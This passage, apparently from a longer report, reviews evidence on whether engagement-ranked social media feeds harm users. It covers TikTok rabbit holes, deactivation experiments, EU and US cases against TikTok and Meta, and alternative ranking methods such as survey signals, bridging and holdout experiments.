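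A platform can break the loop by limiting repetition. If it allowed at most one video in five on the same theme, the proportion of sad videos in the first column would stop at 20%. TikTok has a safeguard of this kind, called dispersion, for what it terms "Concentrated Content". Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined the company's 2025 risk report and found that it does not state how much repetition TikTok tolerates.

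### Test accounts

The simplest way to look for rabbit holes is to open new accounts, have them follow a fixed rule and record what they receive. For *Inside TikTok's Algorithm* (2021), the Wall Street Journal ran more than 100 automated accounts. One lingered on sad videos and skipped most others. After 224 videos, or about 36 minutes of viewing, 93% of what it received was about sadness or depression.

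Amnesty International's *Driven into Darkness* (2023) describes a similar test with automated accounts that posed as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States. After five to six hours, nearly half of the videos shown to accounts that had signalled an interest in mental health were about it and potentially harmful, roughly ten times the amount shown to accounts that had signalled no interest.

A test account has no moods or life outside the app, so if its feed fills up with sad videos, the cause must be the system's response to what the account watched. Such tests are therefore good evidence that the mechanism exists, but not of how common it is. TikTok objected to the Journal's test because real people have varied interests, and the table above supports that objection, since a viewer with a milder leaning ends up with a much more mixed feed. The tests also measure only exposure, because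 a test account can't be harmed.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) used more lifelike automated accounts in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. The accounts first watched what real users had watched. Some then continued with the users' later choices, while others only followed YouTube's recommendations. Following recommendations led to less partisan viewing than the users' own choices did, especially for users who watched a lot of partisan content. The study did not cover distressing videos, for which the result could be different because few people set out to find them.

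### Real people's histories

European law gives people the right to obtain the data a platform holds on them, and many have donated their records to researchers. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere and colleagues, 2024) analysed 9.2 million recommendations to 347 TikTok users. The researchers could trace 30% to 50% of a user's first thousand videos to something the user had done before, such as liking a similar video or following its author. That is a lot of personalisation, but much less than the Journal's sad account received.

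Such averages can hide the people at most risk. In the study by Griffiths and colleagues, the feeds of people with eating disorders contained more than four times as many dieting videos as other people's feeds. Unlike test accounts, records like these show what reached real users, but they can't establish whether the recommender started the process.

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) recorded how 1,181 Americans reached videos on YouTube. Most views of extremist channels came from a small group of people who already held resentful attitudes, and who usually subscribed to such channels or followed links from other sites. YouTube rarely recommended extremist videos to people who weren't already watching them. The data come from 2020, after YouTube had changed its system to recommend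 less of this material, so they don't rule out that the earlier system led people to it.

### What the companies' own researchers found

Platforms have better data than any outsider, and some of their internal research has become public through leaks and lawsuits. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal published Instagram slides that Frances Haugen had disclosed. According to one slide, 32% of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook, which owned Instagram, replied that most girls with this problem said Instagram had made no difference or had helped. It added that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, including loneliness and sadness, girls with the problem were more likely to say Instagram helped than harmed.

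Both accounts can be accurate. If a product makes a third of troubled girls feel worse, that harm is real even if the product helps a smaller number and most are unaffected. But the girls were giving their own view of what had caused their feelings, and people are often wrong about that.

Reuters described a later Meta study in *Instagram shows more 'eating disorder adjacent' content to vulnerable teens* (2025). During the 2023–24 school year, Meta's researchers asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, and 223 said they often did. The researchers then compared the teenagers' answers with a sample of what each had seen on Instagram over three months.

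| Share of posts seen | Teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies | Other teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Posts close to eating-disorder content, such as judgements of body shape | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| All posts on mature themes, risky behaviour, cruelty or suffering | 27% | 13.6% |

A teenager who saw 200 posts a day would therefore see about 21 of the first kind if she often felt bad about her body, and about 7 if she did not. Meta's researchers wrote that they could not tell whether the posts had made teenagers feel worse or whether teenagers who already felt bad had received more of them.

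The study also showed that ordinary moderation doesn't solve the problem, because Meta's screening tools look for posts that break its rules and missed 98.5% of the posts the researchers considered sensitive for teenagers. Meta told Reuters that the research showed its commitment to improving its products, and that it had since halved the amount of age-restricted content teenagers see.

TikTok's internal documents became readable in 2024 when Kentucky's attorney general filed a complaint with faulty redactions. According to NPR, which read them, TikTok's own research linked compulsive use to anxiety, poorer memory and less empathy. The company had also tested a prompt that appeared after an hour of use and that teenagers could dismiss. It reduced their average time on the app from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a drop of about 1.4%. By comparison, the limits that adults set for themselves in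 the experiment by Allcott and colleagues reduced use by 16%.

### Leaving a platform

Researchers have paid people to give up social media to find out whether it causes distress. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues offered $102 to a random group from a sample of 1,661 American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who deactivated gained about an hour a day and spent some of it with friends and family, but they knew less about the news.

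A much larger experiment followed in 2020, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, as part of Meta's project with academics. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) compares people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks with people who did so for only the first week.

| What people gave up | For how long | Improvement in wellbeing, in standard deviations |
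|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 4 weeks | 0.09 |
| Facebook, 2020 | 6 weeks | 0.06 |
| Instagram, 2020 | 6 weeks | 0.04 |

On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20, these average gains across adults are between 0.8 and 1.8 points. In the 2020 data, the gain from leaving Instagram was concentrated among women under 25, although that subgroup analysis was exploratory.

Experiments with young people have been much smaller. *Reducing social media use significantly improves body image in teens, young adults*, the American Psychological Association's summary of Thai, Davis and colleagues (2023), describes a study of 220 students aged 17 to 25 who had symptoms of anxiety or depression. Half limited their social media use to about an hour a day for three weeks and came to feel better about their appearance and weight. The control group's feelings did not change. The result is relevant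 because these students were already distressed, but the experiment was too small and too short to establish the size of the effect.

All these participants knew they had cut down, and many had probably heard that this was good for them. Reuters reported in November 2025 on a 2020 Meta study, code-named Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. According to court filings, Meta ended the work and internally blamed the result on media coverage influencing the participants. Critics accused Meta of burying the evidence. Meta's objection is reasonable in principle and applies to every deactivation study, but if Meta believed the objection, it could have run a better trial.

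Ferguson (2024) raises the same objection from outside the industry. In *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link With Mental Health*, he combined 27 experiments and found an average effect of about 0.09, the same size as the effect of leaving Facebook in 2018, but he could not distinguish it from zero. The two sides therefore disagree less about the size of the average effect than about whether such a small effect is real and, if so, whether it matters.

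### Paying for a platform to vanish

Someone who leaves a platform on her own also loses touch with the people who stay. She might be happier if everyone left, but a trial that removes one person at a time cannot detect this. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) measured it by asking more than 1,000 American college students to put prices on different ways of leaving.

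The researchers asked students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while others kept using it. They then asked how much the students would need, or would pay, to deactivate if other students at their university did too.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users would need to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| What users would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |
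| What people without an account would pay for the others to leave | $67 | $39 |

Taken alone, the first row suggests that TikTok is worth $59 a month to its users, but the second implies that they would be $28 better off if it did not exist. The $87 gap is the cost of being the only one who leaves. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a trap, since each person uses the app because others do, and many would prefer that it did not exist. They estimate that 64% of TikTok's active users and 48% of Instagram's were worse off because the product existed.

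This problem for revealed preference does not depend on impulse. A student may decide, calmly and correctly, that she is better off on Instagram as long as her friends are there, so a timer on her phone would not help her.

The prices come from students, who are unusually likely to have most of their friends on the same apps. The students priced only four weeks away from an app, and someone might enjoy a month's collective break from an app she would not want to lose for good. The prices also cover whole platforms, not just their feeds.

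### How much of this is the recommender?

Facebook arrived at American colleges one by one between 2004 and 2005. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used this as a natural experiment, comparing surveys of students at colleges that already had Facebook with surveys at colleges that did not yet have it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, and the students' answers suggested that unfavourable comparisons with others were the likely reason. Facebook did not yet have a News Feed, let alone one that ranked posts by predicted engagement, so social media can make people unhappy even without a recommender.

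Experiments that change the ranking while people stay on the platform have found little effect on wellbeing. Switching X's algorithm on or off for seven weeks did not detectably change users' wellbeing, and neither did six months of the alternative algorithms in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Moving hostile posts down X's feed made people less angry and sad, but only briefly.

The researchers in those trials altered political posts or the whole ranking, so none of them tested a rabbit hole of repeated videos about weight or sadness. The participants were also adults, most of them presumably in good health. Suppose that such videos worsen wellbeing by 0.5 standard deviations for one user in twenty and don't affect the rest. The average effect would be 0.025 standard deviations, too small for most of these experiments to detect, even though 50,000 of every million users would suffer a serious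 decline.

TikTok may already have the data to answer the question. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, describes an internal review obtained by Bloomberg. The review shows that TikTok withheld a safeguard against repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. One of them was a 16-year-old American boy who died by suicide in 2022 after receiving a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. US senators demanded an explanation from TikTok in August 2026. The boy's death does not show that the safeguard would have saved him. But if TikTok chose the control group at random, comparing the two groups would provide the causal estimate that outside researchers lack.

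### The dispute over "addiction"

Doctors have no agreed diagnosis of social media addiction. The American Psychiatric Association's manual lists gambling as a behavioural addiction, and the World Health Organization's list adds video gaming, but neither includes social media. Economists such as Allcott and colleagues use "addiction" more loosely, to mean habit combined with a failure to cut down.

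Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes Jacqueline Nesi, a psychologist at Brown University, summarising the clinical dispute over whether to call compulsive social media use an addiction. Researchers who favour the term argue that compulsive use shares the main features of other addictions: people lose control over it, feel something like withdrawal when they stop, and carry on although it harms them. They also argue that a diagnosis would make it easier for these people to get treatment.

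Critics consider the evidence of real dependency weak. Most of it comes from questionnaires, other researchers have failed to replicate some findings, and many heavy users are not seriously impaired unless they had problems beforehand. Estimates of how common dependency is also depend heavily on the definition. *Prevalence of social media addiction across 32 nations* (Cheng and colleagues, 2021) found average rates of 5% in studies with strict criteria and 25% in studies with lenient ones.

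People may also be too quick to call themselves addicted. Anderson and Wood (2025), in *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly*, surveyed American adults who used Instagram. About 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms indicating a risk of addiction. In a further experiment, people prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it. If that effect lasts, warning everyone that apps are addictive could make it harder for some people to cut down.

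Nesi thinks addiction may be the right word for a small number of people who can't stop despite serious harm, but not for most users. Techdirt's editor, Mike Masnick, cites her in an attack on the American verdicts against social media companies, but she argues that using the word only for severe cases strengthens the argument for holding platforms accountable.

Much of the argument about recommenders does not depend on whether using them counts as addiction. A teenager who opens TikTok for twenty minutes a day is not addicted, but may see mostly videos about losing weight. Someone who can't stop watching cookery videos may lose sleep without seeing anything distressing.

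### The European case against TikTok

The European Commission has accused TikTok of both kinds of harm, in separate findings under the Digital Services Act. The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their systems create and take effective steps to reduce them. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive. According to Isola, the Commission objected to features including infinite scroll, autoplay and the highly personalised recommender. It suggested that TikTok might have to disable infinite scroll over time and introduce effective breaks, including at night.

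The finding of 6 November concerns the recommender itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes the harm as endless, repeated exposure to content about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. According to Martin, officials deliberately examined videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including "what I eat in a day" videos. They argued that hundreds of these in a row are harmful, even if a single one may be harmless.

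Officials told reporters that they had obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and had analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They concluded that TikTok's safeguards fail:

- Dispersion does not diversify the feed effectively.
- Refreshing the feed helps only briefly.
- The "not interested" button stops working after a while.

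The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users say they want rather than on implicit signals such as viewing time. The KIDS Act, a law it proposed in September 2026, would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement when they recommend content to children.

TikTok has called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", as Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports. The company can now examine the evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

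Outsiders cannot yet judge how strong the Commission's evidence is, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. Isola's reading of TikTok's risk report supports part of the Commission's case. TikTok rated the remaining risk to users as medium, partly based on how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that break no rules, so the number of removals doesn't measure whether dispersion works. TikTok also measured its user controls by how many people used them, not by whether their feeds changed.

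The Commission has to show that TikTok failed to assess a risk properly or reduce it effectively, not that the feed made anyone ill. A company can fail at either even if the average harm turns out to be small, so the finding cannot replace a trial that measures the harm.

### Verdicts, a settlement and a law in the United States

American courts have dealt with similar complaints in very different proceedings. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) covers the first three cases in the table, and Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) gives the dates of the two jury verdicts. Stanciuc's *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (2026) reports the ruling on California's law, and Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026) reports how the Oakland trial ended.

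| Date in 2026 | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Jury in New Mexico | Meta broke consumer law 75,000 times; $375 million penalty |
| 25 March | Jury in Los Angeles | Meta and YouTube were negligent; $6 million for one plaintiff |
| 6 August | Judge in Santa Fe, New Mexico | Meta created a public nuisance; $567 million for treatment and prevention |
| 5 August | Federal judge in California | The state's law on feeds for minors may take effect while companies challenge it |
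| 26 August | Nobody: Meta settled with the states | Up to $17.1 billion and changes for teenagers; no verdict |

The Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed apps that harmed young people and failed to warn them of the dangers. Both companies said they would appeal. In an American civil case, jurors decide whether a claim is more likely true than not, based on evidence about one person. An experiment estimates how much a feature changes the average outcome across many people, so a verdict and an experiment can easily give different results.

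Suppose a feature raises the risk of depression from 10% to 12% and prevents no cases. In every million users, 120,000 become depressed, 20,000 of them because of the feature. For any one of the 120,000, the chance that the feature was the cause is one in six. A jury that asked whether the feature was more likely than not the cause would have to answer no in every case, even though the feature had harmed 20,000 people. A jury can also be right to find that a feature badly harmed one girl, even if the average user comes to no harm.

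Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid of the First Judicial District Court in Santa Fe County ordered Meta to pay $567 million after hearing the second part of New Mexico's case against the company without a jury. He found that Meta had used endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations to keep teenagers on Facebook and Instagram for longer, and that these features had contributed to higher rates of depression, anxiety, self-harm and eating disorders in the state. The $567 million includes $420 million for treatment. Meta said it would appeal.

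This is a finding about a whole population, so it comes closer to the scientific question than the Los Angeles verdict does. But the contribution could be large or small, and the $567 million reflects the cost of services for young people, not a measured effect of the feed. The judge also ordered no changes to the feed. *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars*, by rawveg, quotes a paragraph of the order that grants no relief on "the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms". According to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026), the judge thought ordering such changes could conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech and with Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

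California has gone further by legislating on feeds directly. SB 976 bars platforms from giving minors personalised feeds based on their past behaviour unless a parent consents, and by default it limits a minor's feed to an hour a day. Meta, TikTok and YouTube argued that choosing what to show is protected speech. Judge Edward Davila thought this argument unlikely to succeed and refused to suspend the contested provisions. He reasoned that removing posts about self-harm expresses a value judgement, but a personalised feed is "merely a mirror" of users' own perceived interests, because it shows what the platform predicts they will watch rather than what the platform approves of.

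The image is more useful in law than as a description of recommenders. In the audit of values on X, the algorithm tended to amplify posts that conflicted with what people cared about. Davila did not have to decide whether such feeds harm children, and his ruling is not evidence that they do.

California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to federal court in Oakland on 18 August, in the trial that might have tested the evidence most thoroughly. Lawyers expected it to last through October, but it ended after eight days when Meta settled, denying the allegations and admitting no wrongdoing. The settlement covers 51 attorneys general, from 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026). Texas settled separately for $1 billion, New Mexico had already won in court, and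 Florida is still suing.

Meta guaranteed $12 billion and will owe about $5 billion more if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar terms. TikTok has since settled with Alabama for $116.2 million and will owe another $183.8 million if enough other states join. Keller considers TikTok's promises to change its product weak compared with Meta's, and European officials told reporters that the Alabama deal addresses the recommender in less depth than their own case does.

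Under-18s on Instagram and Facebook will have a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can change, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. (Shahid, 2026, *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*). Infinite scroll will remain, and the chronological feed offered to teenagers will be off by default and cover only the home feed. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University expects few teenagers to switch it on, because people rarely change their default settings and tend to dislike chronological feeds (interviewed in Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). She would have preferred to let teenagers choose the subjects and people their feeds draw on.

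An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and internal documents, which could show whether the limits reduce late-night use and whether teenagers feel better. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents and researchers are unlikely to see the results.

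## Ranking by something other than predicted engagement

The chronological feed that Meta will offer teenagers does not use prediction. The European Commission would let TikTok keep using prediction, but wants it to start from what users say they want. Moehring and colleagues also favour keeping prediction. They think platforms don't have to choose between today's feeds and chronological ones, because they can keep feeds personalised while changing what they predict.

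### Survey answers

A model trained on a small sample of survey answers can predict whether someone would answer "yes" when asked if a post was worth her time. The platform then adds the prediction to the weighted sum:

score = engagement score + (survey weight × probability of answering "yes")

In the earlier example, the photograph of a friend's garden had an engagement score of 0.25 and the attack on cyclists had 0.59. Suppose the model estimates that the viewer has a 70% chance of calling the photograph worth her time and a 25% chance of saying the same about the attack. With a survey weight of 1, the photograph now ranks above the attack.

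| | Engagement score | Survey term | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden photograph | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Attack on cyclists | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.84 |

The photograph comes first at any survey weight above about 0.76.

Real estimates are much less accurate than these. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with experts from seven large platforms, five of which were already using surveys about individual posts. One platform's predictions had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation. A model this inaccurate tends to give every post an estimate close to the average. If it estimated 55% for the photograph and 45% for the attack, their scores would be 0.80 and 1.04, and the attack would again rank first.

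The people who answer the survey may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 10,000 people see posts like the attack. Of these people, 2,000 enjoy a quarrel, and 85% of them would call the post worth their time, compared with 10% of the other 8,000. The true figure is 25%. If one in twenty of the people who enjoy a quarrel answers, but only one in a hundred of the others, the platform gets 180 answers, 93 of them "yes". It estimates 52%, which raises the attack's score to 1.11. A bigger survey with the same imbalance would make the platform more confident in the wrong number. Giving more weight to the answers of underrepresented people would help, but only if the platform can tell the two groups apart.

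The wording of survey questions can also cause problems. "Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, and people nearly always give a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so YouTube has offered answers ranging from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Timing matters as well. Some platforms ask about the last session when the person next opens the app, which might identify viewers who regret having watched clips until one in the morning.

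Even weak predictions can improve a feed. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicting whether readers would say a post was worth their time, which cut views of misinformation by 12%.

### "Not interested"

Pressing "not interested" is an explicit signal, and X's formula already lowers a post's score for predicted presses. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested how well the button works on TikTok's mobile app. They found a way to copy one automated account's viewing history into several new accounts, which could then behave differently from the same starting point.

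In their first test, the original account had watched every cooking video it received. Its copies then went through another 200 videos each.

| What the copies did with cooking videos | Cooking videos as a share of the feed |
|---|---|
| Went on watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Marked them "not interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure was not significantly different from the figure for accounts with no interest in cooking. But the effect did not always last. In 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, some accounts rejected a topic for 200 videos and then began watching it again. The topic returned in 11 runs when the account had only skipped the videos, and in 5 when it had pressed the button.

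A cook who has changed her mind would want the videos back, but someone trying to give up gambling might not want betting videos back, even if he watches a few on a bad evening. The system cannot easily tell these two cases apart. This may be part of what the European Commission means when it says that TikTok's button stops working after a while.

Two studies seem to disagree about how well YouTube's "not interested" button works. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) had automated accounts watch 40 videos on a political or antireligious theme and then try to remove that theme from their recommendations. Pressing the button removed 88% of such recommendations from the home page on average, but had little effect on the suggestions beside a video. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports a randomised experiment with 22,722 volunteers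 in which the same button prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations. The most effective option, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43%.

The automated accounts repeatedly objected to one well-defined theme and watched nothing else in the meantime. Mozilla's volunteers pressed the buttons when they chose to, and may have gone on watching similar videos. Mozilla also counted a recommendation as bad if it resembled a video the person had rejected, but someone who is tired of one video about a medical disaster may not mean to reject all such videos. The button can evidently work, but the second figure is probably closer to an ordinary user's experience.

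Most people never press the "Not interested" button. In a survey of 300 American adults by Liu and colleagues, 44% did not know that YouTube had one, and TikTok hides it in the share menu or behind a long press. At most platforms in the workshop, only a few per cent of users touched any control other than following an account. Defaults matter far more. When Meta let people choose to hide like counts on posts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden.

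Even if only a few users object to posts, a platform can learn from their feedback. Facebook used such feedback to train a model that predicted which posts other people would dislike. According to Cunningham and colleagues, adding the prediction to the ranking raised a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%. People can abuse this method by organising to reject or report an opponent's posts, so some platforms limit how much such feedback counts.

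### Feeds without profiling

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives people a less precise control. In a complaint against YouTube, EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, explains that Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer a recommender that does not use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data such as online behaviour. Under Article 27(3), the setting for choosing this recommender must be "directly and easily accessible".

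A feed can meet the first requirement and still be nearly useless. According to EDRi, people who find their way through YouTube's settings and turn profiling off get a blank screen and lose their watch history. A feed without profiling can also rank by engagement, for example by showing everyone the most-watched videos in the country.

GFF (2025), a German civil rights organisation, complained with three other groups that Meta made the alternative feed on Facebook and Instagram hard to choose and impossible to set as the default. One of those groups, the Dutch organisation Bits of Freedom, also sued Meta. It argued that the apps switched back to the profiled feed at the start of every session, according to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026). The court found that Meta had breached both articles.

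Meta's official auditors, from the accounting firm EY, concluded instead that the option on Facebook was easily accessible. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) quotes this conclusion and notes that their report on Instagram is nearly identical. Finding out whether people can use a setting requires watching them try or counting how many succeed, not just confirming that the setting exists.

Moehring and colleagues describe these feeds as hard to find and little used, and research at Twitter in 2022 found that between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of its ranked feed. Many people have never found the alternative or have tried only a poor one, so low use doesn't show that people prefer the ranked feed.

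### Feeds described in words

A user could write "more gardens, fewer rows about traffic" instead of pressing a button for each post. A language model could then rate every candidate post against the description, and the rating would be included in the score like any other term. The attack on cyclists would rank lower even if she always replies to such posts.

Participants in the 2024 workshop thought this might suit people whose wishes are too varied for a menu of settings, but doubted that users who rarely press a button would write whole sentences. Many people also struggle to say what they want, as the Bluesky experiment with the AI interviewer showed. A description can also go out of date. Someone who asks for no politics in March may miss news of an election in November, and she will not know what the feed has left out.

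### Quality ratings

A post's quality score is the same for every reader. Paid raters judge a sample of posts for, say, accuracy or spam, and a model trained on their judgements scores the rest. Google gives its search raters written guidelines. Some measures of quality don't need raters. Facebook, for example, has measured how much traffic a website attracts from outside Facebook. The platform adds the quality score to the sum it uses to rank posts, or uses it to rank a post lower.

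A quality score can improve a ranking where predicted engagement is most misleading. Several platforms at the workshop had found that predicted engagement is often higher for lower-quality posts, especially posts about politics and health. But somebody has to decide what counts as quality. A rating that penalises rude language, for example, would also remove posts that some readers enjoy. A single score also can't reflect that a dieting video is useful to one viewer and dangerous to another.

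### Approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that win approval from groups who are normally at odds. The platform needs to know who approved of what, and how people divide. One simple score multiplies the approval rates of the two sides:

bridging score = approval on one side × approval on the other

A recommender can score a post by multiplying its approval rates among liberals and conservatives. A post that 80% of liberals and 10% of conservatives approve of then scores 0.08, while one that 40% of each group approve of scores 0.16, even though its average approval is lower. X uses a more elaborate version of this method in Community Notes, where users write corrections to posts and the system displays those that people with differing views rate as helpful.

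A photograph of a puppy would outrank both posts, so a feed ranked only this way might contain little politics. The score also depends on which division the platform chooses to bridge. People in neither large group have little influence on the score, and both groups can agree on something false.

### The Copenhagen experiment

*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2026) compares bridging to engagement-based ranking and to a method meant to make people better informed. The detailed figures below come from a 2024 paper with the same title by Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen.

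The researchers first had 497 Americans vote up, vote down or pass on 72 short arguments about six topics. Three were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The others were predictions that nobody could yet check, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. Another 995 people then stated their beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100, read three posts on each topic and stated their beliefs again. A lottery decided how the researchers had chosen the posts:

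- at random
- by the total number of votes, up or down (plain engagement)
- by upvotes from the reader's own political side (personalised engagement)
- by how evenly upvotes came from liberals and conservatives (bridging)
- by upvotes from the other side and passes from the reader's own (intelligence-based ranking)

The last method looks for arguments that a reader's own side tends to overlook.

For the matters of opinion, the researchers measured whether beliefs moved closer together. For the predictions, they measured the squared distance between the belief and the truth, with the truth set at 100 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. July 2023 did set the record, so if a group's average belief in a record July rose from 60 to 70, its error would have fallen from 40² = 1,600 to 30² = 900.

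The researchers then drew many random groups of 100 people from each condition and compared them. The table shows how often a group with the alternative ranking did better, averaged over three topics. A figure of 50% would mean no difference.

| Compared with | Bridging: consensus | Intelligence-based: accuracy of the group's average | Intelligence-based: accuracy of individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
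| Personalised engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Random posts | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Plain engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| The other alternative | 33% | 57% | 59% |

The personalised engagement feed, the closest to what commercial platforms do, did worst on all three measures. But its readers found their posts more insightful than readers of the other feeds found theirs, so anyone who chose a feed by asking readers whether the posts were insightful would have picked the one that misled people most.

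The alternatives to engagement-based ranking did less well than the headlines suggest. Bridging produced more consensus than personalised engagement ranking but less than random posts. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* presents intelligence-based ranking as more accurate than engagement-based ranking, but this is true only when the engagement ranking is personalised. Non-personalised engagement ranking was clearly more accurate than intelligence-based ranking, although readers rated its posts the least civil and most emotional.

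Results also varied widely by topic. With only three predictions, a method that happened to pick arguments on the winning side would look accurate. The random groups all came from the same 200 or so people in each condition, so the percentages do not show how reliably the result would recur with new people. Each feed had only three posts, and people answered immediately after seeing them. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of ranking can change beliefs, but weak evidence about which alternative a platform should adopt. The longer trials on Bluesky and in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested related designs on real feeds.

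### Retention

A platform could also rank posts by how likely they are to keep people using it over the next year. The effect of a single post is hard to estimate, because a person sees thousands of posts in a year and leaves at most once. Companies therefore use retention mainly to choose the ranking weights and to decide which changes to keep.

Measuring how ranking weights affect user retention takes very large tests. If 80% of users normally remain after a year, a company needs about 100,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of half a percentage point. It would need to repeat the test for every set of weights it wanted to try. Experts at the workshop had some rules of thumb instead, such as that bookmarks and long comments are better signs of lasting use than quick likes.

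Retention is harder to inflate with clickbait than clicks are, but it doesn't show that users benefit, because a casino's compulsive gamblers also come back every year.

### Why short tests mislead

Companies usually test a change for a week or two before they launch it. Suppose a change immediately increases the time each user spends by 2%, but annoys people so much that an extra 0.5% of users leave each month. After two weeks, total time is up 1.7%, so the company adopts the change. After four months the gain is gone, and after a year total time is down 4%.

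At both YouTube and Facebook, the effect of ranking by quality on how much people used the site has reversed over time. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's by three months. Facebook took some of the quality terms out of the ranking for a random group of users. These users were seeing about 0.4% more posts after a month, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

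Harm to people can develop even more slowly. A feed that keeps someone up ten minutes later each night, or gradually makes her more dissatisfied with her body, may have no measurable effect within two weeks. A company that makes dozens of changes a year could approve each one on good evidence from short tests and still end up with a worse feed.

### Year-long comparisons

*Better Feeds*, by Moehring and colleagues for the Knight-Georgetown Institute (2025), proposes requiring platforms to run holdout experiments, which exempt a random group of users from design changes for at least 12 months. Platforms would start a new group every year and publish the aggregate results. They would compare each group with other users on how many still use the platform after one, six and twelve months, what they say about their experience, and measures such as wellbeing.

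An independent auditor would check the comparison, because a company could make its new feed look good by neglecting the old one, for instance by not retraining its models. The company could still give both groups changes meant only to prevent immediate harm, such as a safeguard against suicidal content.

A holdout would show whether a year's changes made things better or worse, but not which change was responsible. It would also compare this year's feed with last year's, so if both were equally harmful, the results would look reassuring. People in the holdout would still read posts by authors who write for the new feed. To measure the harm of the whole feed, researchers would need a group with a substantially different ranking.

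The other proposals would make the results easier to interpret and act on. Platforms would disclose the data and weights used in their rankings, and the metrics they use to judge the teams that build those rankings. They would offer at least one feed designed for what users want on reflection, and make it the default for minors. A platform that did not know what serves minors in the long run would have to give them an unpersonalised feed. Outside the United States, where constitutional limits on regulating speech are looser, the proposals would extend the default feed designed for what users want on reflection to adults.

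### What a platform stands to lose

Changing the ranking can be expensive for a company that sells adverts, because it has less advertising space to sell when people use the platform less. In the 2020 experiments, the chronological feed cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter users in a long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. Gentler changes, such as those in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, cost much less.

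Platforms may recover some of the loss over time. Many workshop participants believed that ranking for quality improves retention, and several platforms had found that at least one of their survey predictions was associated with better retention. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for the survey finding. A manager who has to show growth this quarter therefore weighs a visible loss against a possible gain next year that someone else may get credit for.

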